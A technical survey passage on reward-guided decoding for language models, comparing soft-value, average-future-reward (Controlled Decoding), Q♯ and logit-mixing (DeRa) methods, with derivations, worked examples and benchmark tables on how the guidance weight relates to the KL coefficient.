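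The soft value approaches the average future reward as λ approaches 0, and rises toward the highest reward the base model could still reach as λ grows. Variance in future reward raises a token's soft value because later guidance can steer toward the better completions. A prefix with a wide spread of outcomes therefore has a higher value under strong guidance than under the base model.

This can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose the base model is equally likely to pick a safe token, which always leads to a reward of 1, or a risky one, which leads to 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The safe token has the higher average future reward, 1 compared with 0.9, but the risky token has the higher soft value once the weight exceeds about 0.25. The last column of the table shows a decoder that uses the scorer for λ = 0.1 at every weight.

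| λ | Soft value of the risky token | Probability of the risky token, exact scorer | Probability of the risky token, scorer for λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

With the old scorer, raising the weight moves the decoder in the wrong direction. At λ = 4, its expected reward is about 1.35, compared with 1.74 for the exact decoder.

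The M_t terms show that this problem is general. Let s be the soft value for a weight μ, and let the decoder use a larger weight λ. The average of exp(μ × change in score) under the base model is 1 at every step, by the definition of the soft value. M_t is the average of the same quantity raised to the power λ/μ. It is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality, and it exceeds 1 wherever the next token can change the soft value. The product of the M_t therefore generally differs between responses, and the decoder's distribution is no longer in the family of tilted distributions. Raising λ from 1 to 4 with a fixed scorer doesn't cut the KL coefficient to a quarter, even if the scorer was perfect at λ = 1.

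The exception is when the distributions of future reward after each candidate token have the same shape and differ only in their means. The terms after the mean in the expansion are then the same for every token, so they cancel in the softmax and the same scorer is exact at every weight.

Changing the sampling temperature has a similar effect. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, maximize the chance that a response passes a verifier, subject to a minimum entropy for the output and a limit on how improbable it may be under the base model. Their optimal decoder uses a temperature and a prefix scorer called the verifier potential, which reduces to the soft value at temperature 1. The potential depends on the multipliers for both constraints, so a scorer fitted for one temperature is generally wrong at another, even if the weight on the verifier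 stays the same.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

The formulas are simplest when a response either succeeds or fails, as with a math answer that is right or wrong. Let p(h) be the probability that the base model succeeds from h. The average of exp(λ × reward) is then (1 − p) × 1 + p × e^λ, so the exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by

1 + p(hv) × (e^λ − 1)

Suppose the success probability is 0.02 after one token and 0.20 after another. At λ = 1 the multipliers are 1.03 and 1.34, so the better token gains by a factor of only 1.3. At λ = 4 it gains by a factor of 5.7, and at λ = 10 by 9.98. The factor can never exceed 10, the ratio of the two success probabilities. As λ grows, the rule tends to

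π_ref(v | h) × p(hv) / p(h)

which is the base model's next-token distribution conditioned on success. Beyond that point a larger weight does nothing, since every response already succeeds.

The weight at which this happens depends on how hard the problem is. Over whole responses, the tilted distribution multiplies the base model's odds of success by e^λ. If the base model solves a problem one time in a thousand, λ must be about 6.9 to make success as likely as failure. If it solves the problem half the time, the same λ lowers the failure rate to about one in a thousand.

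With this kind of reward, a classifier that estimates p(h) gives the exact multiplier at any weight λ without retraining, provided the decoder uses the formula above. Using exp(λ × p(hv)) as the multiplier instead guides decoding by the average future reward, and so samples from a different distribution.

### Twist functions

Zhao and colleagues approach the exact scorer from the theory of sampling. Their target is the base model's probability for a whole response times a potential, which is any nonnegative function of the finished text. A twist function ψ_t multiplies the base model's probability for the first t tokens. The optimal twist is the one that gives those tokens exactly the probability they have under the target. Zhao and colleagues prove that it equals, up to a constant, the base model's average of the potential over completions. If the potential is exp(λ × reward), the log of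 the optimal twist is therefore λ × V_λ plus a constant that is the same for every prefix of that length. (Their symbol β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to λ here.)

The definition also covers potentials that don't come from a reward. For example, if the potential is the probability that a finished review has five stars, the optimal twist is the probability of five stars given the text so far.

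There are several ways to learn twists, and Zhao and colleagues compare the training losses:

- Soft Q-learning penalizes the squared difference between the log of a prefix's twist and the log of the base model's average twist one token later. In the notation above, this is (log M_t)², so the loss pushes each M_t toward 1. A separate term ties the last twist to the true potential.
- FUDGE, a method from Yang and Klein, trains a classifier to predict whether the base model's completion of a prefix will succeed.
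- Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduce, raises the twist on the beginnings of responses from the target and lowers it on beginnings that the current twists favor. It needs samples from the target. When exact samples aren't available, the method approximates them by reweighting responses from its current sampler.

Twists learned for exp(λ × reward) work for only one value of λ, so changing the weight means learning new ones, unless the reward is 0 or 1 and the twist is a success probability. *Universal Reasoner* has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues train a small language model by reinforcement learning and add its log-probabilities to those of the frozen model. They prove that if the combined model reaches the optimum, the small model's log-probabilities equal the soft value divided by β, up to a constant shared by the candidate tokens. The small model is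 therefore trained for one value of β.

### Q♯: one network for many weights

Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains a network to predict the whole distribution of the final reward under base-model completions for each prefix and candidate token. At generation time, the decoder averages exp(λ × reward) over this distribution and multiplies the token's base probability by the result. The distribution doesn't depend on λ, so changing λ changes only the decoder's calculation and requires no retraining.

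If the reward is 0 or 1, the network outputs a single success probability. Otherwise it sorts rewards into bins and predicts a probability for each bin. Both versions train like ordinary classifiers. The training loop is as follows:

1. Start with an untrained network and an empty dataset.
2. Combine the current network with the base model to get a guided decoder.
3. Pick a random position in the response. Let the guided decoder write everything before that position.
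4. Let the base model write the rest, and record the final reward.
5. Store every prefix and next token from the switch onward, each labeled with that reward.
6. After collecting a batch of responses, refit the network on all the data gathered so far.
7. Return to step 2 with the new network, and stop when performance levels off.

The switch in the middle serves two purposes. The labels have to come from base-model completions because the soft value is an average over those. But during generation the network will score the guided decoder's prefixes, which can look different from the base model's text. If the training data came only from the base model, the network might score these prefixes wrongly even if it were accurate on typical ones.

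Zhou and colleagues found that two rounds of the loop were enough. The second round raised accuracy on a validation set of grade-school math problems from 82.3% to 83.5%. They mostly used β = 0.1, or λ = 10, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the network is accurate, sampling with these settings is close to sampling from the base model conditioned on a correct answer, except on prefixes where the base model's chance of answering correctly is below about one in a thousand.

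One network can serve many weights exactly only if it is perfect. A larger λ puts more emphasis on rare, high rewards, which are the hardest part of the distribution to learn. Suppose one completion in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The correct multiplier is 1.002 at λ = 1 and 23 at λ = 10. A network that rounds the one-in-a-thousand chance down to zero outputs 1 in both cases, which is nearly correct at λ = 1 but too small by a factor of 23 at λ = 10. A larger λ also leads the decoder to prefixes that are rare in training data collected at a smaller weight.

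General guarantees weaken in the same way. Madhow and colleagues bound the total variation distance between π* and a decoder that uses estimated soft values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound is e^(2λ)/2 times a measure of the total error in the estimates of λ × V_λ. The multiplier is 3.7 at λ = 1 and about 1,490 at λ = 4. This is a worst-case bound. For 0/1 rewards, Zhou and colleagues prove a better guarantee for Q♯, which depends on 1/p instead of growing exponentially with λ. An accurate classifier therefore remains useful at large weights as long as the base model has a reasonable chance of success.

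## Guiding with the average future reward

Estimating the soft value requires averaging exponentials, and each estimate is correct for only one guidance weight. Many decoders therefore score prefixes with the simpler average future reward, which is the expected final reward if the base model completes the response. The best-known example is Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.). With this scorer, λ is exactly an inverse KL coefficient for a single token choice, but only approximately for a whole response.

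### The problem that Controlled Decoding solves

Let V(h) be the average future reward of a prefix h. At each prefix, Controlled Decoding looks for the next-token distribution π that maximizes

λ × (E_π[V(hv)] − V(h)) − KL(π(· | h) ‖ π_ref(· | h))

The term in parentheses is the advantage, the amount by which the average future reward changes when π picks the next token v instead of the base model. The base model's own advantage is zero, because V(h) is already the average of V(hv) over the base model's choices. Theorem 2.1 in the paper gives the unique solution:

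π_λ(v | h) = π_ref(v | h) × exp(λ × V(hv)) / Z(h)

The proof is the same as for whole responses, with V in place of the reward. If we divide the objective by λ, each nat of KL divergence subtracts 1/λ units of reward, so λ = 1/β exactly in this problem.

The objective describes a decoder that guides one token and then lets the base model write the rest. For such a decoder, V(hv) is the true expected reward of choosing v, and the divergence at that token is the divergence of the whole response. Controlled Decoding, however, guides every token. When it chooses the fifth token, it scores each candidate as if the base model would write everything from the sixth onward, although it will guide those tokens too.

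Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their per-token problem is more restrictive than the whole-response problem behind the usual fine-tuning methods. They also point out that their plots measure KL over whole responses, which favors methods that directly optimize the tradeoff between reward and whole-response KL.

Later papers don't always distinguish the two problems. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) starts from the KL-regularized objective and presents the per-token rule, with the expected future reward in the exponent, as its solution. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) derive the rule separately for each decoding step. They note that if the KL limit applies to each step, the multiplier must vary with the prefix, so a single λ can't represent it.

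### Training the scorer

Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, follows the earlier FUDGE method. The base model writes a response, the reward function rates it, and the scorer learns to predict that rating from every prefix of the response. A single response's rating is a noisy label for its prefixes, but training minimizes squared error, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average rating. They prove that, under regularity assumptions, this training converges to the best fit to V.

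The second way, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's average future reward, V, equals the average of V one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The scorer is trained to predict this weighted average, computed from its own current predictions, and to predict the actual reward at the end marker. CD-Q can learn from any existing rated text, so the base model doesn't have to write new responses, though it must still supply its next-token probabilities.

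When the reward was response length, CD-Q's predictions for finished responses were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's. Neither training target contains the guidance weight λ, so changing it doesn't require a new scorer.

### The bias against uncertain prefixes

The identity for guided decoders shows what this simplification costs. Relative to the tilted distribution, a guided decoder divides the probability of each response by the product of the terms M_t, where M_t is the base model's average of exp(λ × change in score) at token t. With the average future reward as the scorer, the change in score is zero on average. For small λ this gives

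M_t ≈ exp(λ² × variance/2)

where the variance is that of the change in score at that token. Tokens on which a lot depends therefore have large M_t, and the decoder makes responses that pass through them less likely than they should be.

The expected variances of all the later steps add up to σ², the variance of the final reward after a given prefix. Compared with the exact rule, average-reward guidance underweights a candidate token by a factor of about exp(λ²σ²/2), a formula that is exact if future rewards are normally distributed. If σ is 0.3, the factor is 1.05 at λ = 1, 2.1 at λ = 4 and 90 at λ = 10. A factor common to all candidates cancels, so only differences in σ between them matter.

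The end marker is an extreme case because the reward is certain once the response has ended, so σ is zero. If stopping and continuing have the same average reward, but continuing could turn out well or badly, average-reward guidance stops more often than the tilted distribution does.

For small weights, the two rules agree. If rewards lie in a range of width B, Hoeffding's lemma limits the missing factor to at most exp(λ²B²/8). For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 1.13 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 4. The largest factor possible at λ = 4 is about 5.3, which occurs when the reward is 1 with probability of about 0.23 and 0 otherwise.

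The identity also guarantees a minimum reward. By Jensen's inequality, no M_t is below 1, and the formula for a guided decoder's penalized reward then gives

expected reward of the guided decoder ≥ expected reward of the base model + KL/λ

If the averages are exact and the decoder samples from the whole vocabulary, guidance can't lower the expected reward below the base model's at any weight. However, a larger weight can still give a lower expected reward than a smaller one.

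### An example in which more guidance lowers the reward

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The values in the table are for a base model that is equally likely to take either branch.

| λ | Average-reward guidance: probability of right | Reward | KL | Exact rule: probability of right | Reward | KL |
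|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.112 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.444 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.757 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.439 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 3.65 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.106 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 3.69 |

Once the decoder is on the right branch, average-reward guidance gets the reward of 1 about 89% of the time at λ = 5 and 99.9% of the time at λ = 10. But the score for entering that branch is 0.05 at every λ, because it is the average reward when the unguided base model makes the second choice. The left branch scores 0.1, so a larger λ makes the decoder more likely to go left. The expected reward peaks at about 0.47 near λ = 6.6 and then falls toward 0.1. The reward in this example is exact, so the fall is not caused by exploiting a flawed reward model.

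The right branch's multiplier is too small by a factor of 1.03 at λ = 1, 6.5 at λ = 5 and 669 at λ = 10. The variance formula predicts factors of only 1.02, 1.8 and 10.8. It underestimates the error because the reward is highly skewed, with a rare but large value.

At equal weights, average-reward guidance has a lower divergence than the exact rule in this table, so a fair comparison holds the divergence fixed. The exact rule at λ = 3.7 has about the same divergence as average-reward guidance at λ = 5 (1.02 nats), but a higher reward (0.49 compared with 0.44). A larger weight doesn't always move average-reward guidance further from the base model. Its divergence falls between λ = 10 and λ = 100, which can't happen with a tilted distribution.

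Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the weight grows, average-reward guidance ends up always going left and the exact rule always going right. They give the limiting divergences as log(1/p_L) and log(1/p_R) respectively, where p_L and p_R are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. But log(1/p_R) omits the exact rule's selection of the reward of 1 on the right branch, which adds log 20, or 3.00 nats. Average-reward guidance therefore has the higher limiting divergence only if the base model goes right more than twenty times as often as left.

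Some papers define the ideal scorer differently. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected reward when the optimal policy completes the response. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* uses the highest expected reward that any policy could reach. Neither definition subtracts the KL penalty on later tokens, so both give the risky branch too high a score, whereas the average future reward gives it too low a score. The table compares the scorers at λ = 5, where the KL penalty is 0.2 per nat. They all score the left branch 0.1.

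| Scorer | Score of right branch | Probability of right | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average future reward | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Soft value | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Expected reward under the optimal policy | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Highest reachable expected reward | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Overrating the branch costs less than underrating it here, but that depends on the numbers in the example.

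### The Controlled Decoding experiments

The original experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used the small model PaLM 2-XXS as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. Mudgal and colleagues compared token-level guidance with best-of-N and with three fine-tuning methods, PPO, DPO and IPO. They also tested their own blockwise variant, in which the base model generates N continuations of a fixed number of tokens, the scorer selects the best one, and the process repeats until the response ends.

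The blockwise variant has no guidance weight. Its steering strength depends on the number of candidates and the block length, and it becomes best-of-N when a single block covers the whole response. Its results are therefore evidence about the scorer, but provide little evidence about whether λ equals 1/β.

The first experiment used the logarithm of the response length as the reward because it is free of noise and can't be overoptimized. Token-level guidance gave a better tradeoff between reward and KL than all three fine-tuning methods. Blockwise CD-Q did better still, and with N = 6 it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-N with N = 50.

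The paper's bounds on the divergence show how this is possible. For best-of-N the bound is log N − (N−1)/N, which is 2.93 nats for N = 50. The blockwise variant adds this amount once per block, so three blocks with N = 6 have a total bound of 2.88 nats. Choosing among six options three times allows 216 combinations, although the decoder generates only six candidates at a time.

Token-level guidance did much worse when the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, improving little on the baselines. Both blockwise versions improved substantially but didn't match best-of-N. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the responses against the base model's. On summarization, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-N.

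On the helpfulness task, which was tested with blocks of up to 32 tokens, shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same divergence. This fits the variance bias, since with shorter blocks the decoder makes more choices and so relies more often on scores that don't account for later guidance. It also fits a simpler explanation, that predictions from short fragments are poor, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. On finished responses, the two scorers agreed with human preferences on about 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training labels.

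Blockwise CD-Q also combines well with fine-tuning. With N = 8 on a DPO-tuned model, it performed about as well as with N = 32 on the original model. Both had a divergence of about 5 nats, but with the DPO-tuned model, half of that came from the fine-tuning.

### Average-reward guidance against Q♯ on math problems

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two rules. They guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models with scorers built from a 1-billion-parameter model, and tested them on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and a 500-problem sample of MATH (competition problems). The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of a single sampled answer.

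| Benchmark and base model | Base accuracy | Average-reward accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | Average-reward KL | Q♯ KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The two methods differ little in accuracy. With 500 problems and one answer to each, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.4-point gap on MATH with Llama 3.1. But Q♯ was more accurate in all four settings, and average-reward guidance had two to three times the divergence of Q♯.

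The rules' multipliers may explain this. When the reward is 0 or 1, both methods use p, the base model's probability of reaching a correct answer after a given token. Q♯, the exact rule, multiplies the token's probability by 1 + p × (e^λ − 1), while average-reward guidance multiplies it by exp(λp). Suppose p is 90% for one token and 100% for another. At λ = 10, Q♯ favors the second token by a factor of 1.11, and average-reward guidance favors it by a factor of 2.7. If the probabilities are 50% and 100%, the factors are 2 and 148.

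The exact rule can't favor one token over another by more than the ratio of their success probabilities, but average-reward guidance has no such limit. Over a solution with hundreds of tokens, it applies many strong preferences that increase the KL divergence but hardly change the chance of success. If the estimate of p is noisy, it also amplifies differences that aren't real.

Varying the weight on GSM8K validation problems showed the same pattern. As 1/η (the paper's notation for λ) increased, the divergence of average-reward guidance rose steeply, and its accuracy eventually fell below the unguided model's. Q♯'s divergence grew much more slowly, and Q♯ was more accurate at equal divergence.

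The variance bias alone can't explain the fall below the base model, because average-reward guidance with exact averages never does worse than the base model. Errors in the scorer are the likely cause, though limiting the choice to the most likely tokens could also contribute. The two methods also differ in how they are trained. Zhou and colleagues describe average-reward methods as using squared error on a fixed dataset, whereas Q♯ uses a classification loss and collects new data with the guided decoder. In their ablations on GSM8K, replacing squared error with the classification loss raised Q♯'s validation accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3%. This gain and the gain from a second round of data are each larger than the 0.6-point gap between the methods on the GSM8K test set.

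Q♯ was also far from the tilted distribution. Llama 3's majority vote over eight answers was correct on 85.8% of the GSM8K problems, so the base model can solve at least that many. At λ = 10, an exact decoder would solve nearly all of these with a single answer, but Q♯ solved 78.4% of the full set. So the experiment shows that the exact formula works better with imperfect scorers, but doesn't measure how either formula performs when the scorer is right.

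Larger models gave similar results. With the same 1-billion-parameter scorer, Q♯ raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, with a divergence of 4.98. A 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1% with almost the same divergence.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Li and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarize Reddit posts and plotted reward against KL for two average-reward methods, FUDGE and a related method, VAS. With both methods, reward declined once the token-level KL exceeded 0.4. The reward was measured with the same reward model that had labeled the scorers' training data, so a mismatch between that reward model and human preferences doesn't explain the decline.

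Their own method first trains the scorer on four base-model responses per prompt, then trains it again on responses from the guided decoder. At a KL of 0.8, it reached a reward of about 3.5, while the other methods stayed below 3.2. The authors attribute the gain to better coverage of the prefixes that a guided decoder reaches. Retraining also makes the scorer estimate the average reward under guidance, so it gives higher scores to prefixes from which the guided decoder can reach a good outcome. The expansion in λ suggests that this can overcorrect. If the guided decoder were already optimal, the average reward under guidance would be about mean + λ × variance, whereas the soft value is about mean + (λ/2) × variance.

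In 2026, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tested Controlled Decoding on newer models as a baseline, with mixed results. Another baseline was ARGS, which applies the reward model directly to partial text. With Qwen3-8B on a helpfulness dataset, the average reward was 2.76 for the base model, 3.09 for Controlled Decoding and 3.23 for ARGS. On a second dataset, the averages were 2.95, 3.10 and 3.26. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, Controlled Decoding brought no improvement on either dataset, while ARGS raised the reward from −0.24 to 1.87 on the first and from 1.62 to 2.97 on the second. All methods used greedy-based decoding, so these results reflect the quality of the scorers more than the role of λ as an inverse KL coefficient. They show that a scorer with a better theoretical justification can perform worse than a cruder one if it is poorly trained.

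Einbinder and colleagues object to using exponential guidance for safety because it also changes responses that would have been safe anyway. Suppose one token leaves a 90% chance of a safe response and another leaves 99%. Conditioning on safety would favor the second by a factor of 1.1. Average-reward guidance favors it by about the same factor at λ = 1, but by a factor of 90 at λ = 50. Larger weights also amplify errors in the scores. If no score is off by more than 0.05, the worst-case error in the next-token distribution, measured by total variation distance, is 0.025 at λ = 1 and 0.24 at λ = 10.

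Their alternative removes every token whose estimated chance of leading to a safe response is below a threshold, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. With exact estimates, a threshold of 0.5 would disturb at most 11% of the safe responses to a prompt that the base model answers safely 90% of the time. In their experiments, this filter gave better tradeoffs between safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model than the existing methods they tested.

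### When the average is good enough

The strongest practical argument for using the average future reward is that it is easy to estimate. Suppose future rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a developer wants to estimate a token's multiplier to within about 10% from base-model completions. If λσ = 1, this takes about 100 completions for the average-reward multiplier and 170 for the exact one. If λσ = 3, it takes about 900 and 810,000, because a few very high rewards dominate the average of exponentials in the exact multiplier. A learned scorer shares information between prefixes, so it needs far fewer completions for each, but it still has to learn from the same rare rewards. At large weights, a developer may therefore have to accept a biased scorer that estimates the average reward accurately, because the estimates from an unbiased scorer may be mostly noise.

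The average is also exact when the next token determines the outcome. Zhou and colleagues tested this case with star-shaped graphs, in which a model has to find the path from the center to a given endpoint. Ordinary training had taught the model to pick the first step at random and then follow that path to its end. After the first step, the base model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so the variance of the reward is close to zero and the soft value nearly equals the average. Average-reward guidance and Q♯ both reached nearly perfect accuracy, while the fine-tuning methods REINFORCE and RPO did no better than picking a path at random.

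*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a per-step rule of the same form for a system that generates each recommended item as a short series of codes, which leaves little room for errors to build up. A scorer predicts user feedback, such as a click, from the codes chosen so far, and the system converts this prediction to log-odds before dividing by β. On two public datasets, recommendations were most accurate at a moderate β. In a two-week test on the livestreaming service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, the method raised the click-through rate by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. The system uses beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring candidates instead of sampling, so the test shows that the scores are useful but not that β sets the divergence.

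A similar rule can shorten a model's answers. *Length Value Model* (2026) tilts the next-token probabilities by a learned value for response length, with negative weights producing shorter answers. At a given length, this gave more accurate solutions than cutting responses off at a token limit, but that baseline is easy to beat because truncated answers are all counted as wrong. A more demanding comparison used Qwen3-30B on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. The guided model compared favorably at equal length with a model trained by reinforcement learning with a length penalty.

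When the reward is 0 or 1, a Controlled Decoding scorer estimates the success probability that the exact rule uses, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the two scorers.

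## Mixing the logits of a tuned and an untuned model

A developer who has already tuned a model against a reward doesn't need a separate prefix scorer, because the ratio of the tuned model's next-token probabilities to the base model's shows how strongly the tuning favors each token. If the tuned model is the optimum for KL coefficient β, the log of this ratio equals the change in soft value divided by β. Adding the log-ratio to the base model's log-probabilities with a weight of 1 recovers the tuned model. Using a different weight gives a model tuned with a different coefficient, exactly if the weight is applied to the probabilities of whole responses, but only approximately if a decoder applies it token by token.

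### From one tuned model to other KL coefficients

Let π_β be the optimum for coefficient β. Its probability for a response, divided by the base model's, is exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Liu and colleagues raise this ratio to a power w and multiply by the base probability:

π_ref(y | x) × ( π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^w ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(w × r(x, y)/β)

Z(x)^w cancels in the normalization, so the result is the tilted distribution for coefficient β/w. The reward itself has dropped out, so the method needs only the two models' probabilities. (Liu and colleagues' own symbol for w is λ, which here remains the weight on the reward, w/β.)

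In the three-reply example, tuning with β = 1 gives the curt, polite and warm replies probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. If we square each reply's ratio of tuned to base probability, multiply by the base probability and renormalize, we get 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, the same probabilities that tuning with β = 0.5 would give.

### What mixing at each token leaves out

Renormalizing over all responses is infeasible, so decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the method of Liu and colleagues, applies the formula to each next token. This amounts to mixing the two models' logits:

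softmax( w × tuned logits + (1 − w) × base logits )

The decoder has to run both models, which doubles its time and memory. Mixing the models' parameters instead avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse.

The softmax divides by a factor that depends on the prefix h:

Σ_v π_β(v | h)^w × π_ref(v | h)^(1−w) = exp( (w − 1) × D_w )

D_w is the Rényi divergence of order w of the tuned model from the base model at that prefix. For two distributions P and Q, it is

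D_w(P ‖ Q) = 1/(w − 1) × log Σ_v P(v)^w × Q(v)^(1−w)

This formula is undefined at w = 1, but its limit there is the KL divergence. *Beyond the Point Mass* (2026) cites the standard result that Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises.

The factor is the M_t in the identity for guided decoders, so DeRa's probability for a response is the whole-response formula divided by the product of these factors. At w = 0 and w = 1, the factor is 1 because it sums a single model's probabilities, so mixing is exact. For w above 1, the factor exceeds 1 at prefixes where the models disagree, and DeRa produces responses that pass through those prefixes too rarely. For w between 0 and 1, the factor is below 1 at those prefixes, and DeRa produces such responses too often.

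With the three replies, the error is small. At w = 2, DeRa chooses "Sorry" 84% of the time instead of 87%, because the factor is 1.25 after "Sorry" and 1 after "Noted". The error can be much larger. Suppose every reply has two tokens, and both models begin with "Sure" or "Well" with equal probability. After "Sure", the models agree. After "Well", the base model gives two possible endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model reverses them.

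| w | D_w after "Well" (nats) | Leftover factor | Exact probability of "Well" | DeRa's probability of "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 8.11 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 5,905 | 0.9998 | 0.50 |

The two models give "Well" the same probability, so no weight w can make DeRa select it more often, although its probability under the exact distribution rises with w.

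When the models differ only slightly at each token, the log of the factor is approximately w(w − 1) times the KL divergence at that token. If these divergences add up to 3 nats along one response and 5 nats along another, DeRa at w = 0.5 overweights the second response relative to the first by a factor of about 1.6. At w = 2, DeRa underweights the second response by a factor of about 55. This is a good reason to expect interpolation between two models to be more accurate than extrapolation beyond the tuned one.

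*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared token-level and whole-response mixing by multiplying the probabilities that GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist is" and after "My favorite author is", and scoring 200 completions. The whole-response products correlated at 0.958 with the probabilities GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist and author is". The token-level products correlated at only 0.090, because they favored openings that suit both prompts, as in "a great guy", over names like Carl Sagan. This shows that normalizing at each token can change a ranking almost completely, although the test used only one pair of prompts and multiplied two distributions instead of extrapolating from one to the other.

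### DeRa against retrained models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at the coefficients it was meant to imitate. In a toy task, a small T5 model tuned with β = 0.1 summarized news articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 otherwise. As w varied, DeRa and the retrained models had similar rewards and length distributions. This is an easy test for large w, because at the exact optimum for β = 0.1 the odds of a correct length are already e^10, or about 22,000, times the base model's.

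A harder test was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a T5-Large model and a learned reward. Liu and colleagues again tuned with β = 0.1 and set w to values from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to KL coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates stayed close to those of the retrained models, even for w above 1. Based on DeRa's win rates, β = 0.1 appeared too high, and retraining with lower coefficients confirmed this.

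A second metric was less favorable to DeRa, and the gap between DeRa and the retrained models grew with w. This metric measures how often a model gives the summary that people preferred a higher average log-probability per token than the one they rejected. It uses the models' probabilities directly, so it is better evidence than the win rates about whether DeRa reaches the distribution for β/w. The win rates show that DeRa can help choose a coefficient for retraining, a use that requires much less accuracy. Neither metric compares the divergences from the base model, and a retrained network isn't necessarily the exact optimum either.

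Liu and colleagues also used DeRa in this way on Zephyr-7b, a chat model tuned with β = 0.1. Scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench were about as high at w = 0.5 as at w = 1, so they retrained the model with β = 0.2. The new model scored 7.23 against the original's 7.37 and kept more of the base model's mathematical ability.

In another demonstration, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. At w = 0.011 it invented content, such as a claim about low-income borrowers. At w = 2 it kept to the given arguments. At w = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray strings such as "text20". These are single outputs with no retrained models for comparison, so they don't show whether the incoherence comes from mixing the logits or from the low KL coefficient.

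Mixing has a weakness that would produce stray strings. Suppose the base model gives a junk token a probability of one in a million, and the tuned model gives it one in ten thousand. At w = 2, the token's weight before normalization is 0.01, which does little harm. At w = 5, its weight is 10,000, while a token that both models give a probability of 0.5 still has a weight of 0.5. Tuning rarely tests such improbable tokens, so the hundredfold ratio may be an accident of training, but extrapolation amplifies it as if it were strong evidence of reward.

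### Training on the mixture

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoid running two models by training one to match the mixed next-token probabilities. Their base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model that writes long solutions, and their tuned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which further training had made more accurate and more concise. They trained for 200 steps at each w. The table gives percentage accuracy on three sets of competition problems and the average reduction in solution length.

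| w | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | none |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37% |
| 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42% |
| 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 48% |
| 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51% |

Solutions kept getting shorter as w grew, but accuracy peaked at around w = 1.5. (The peak is uncertain, since each AIME set has only 30 problems.)

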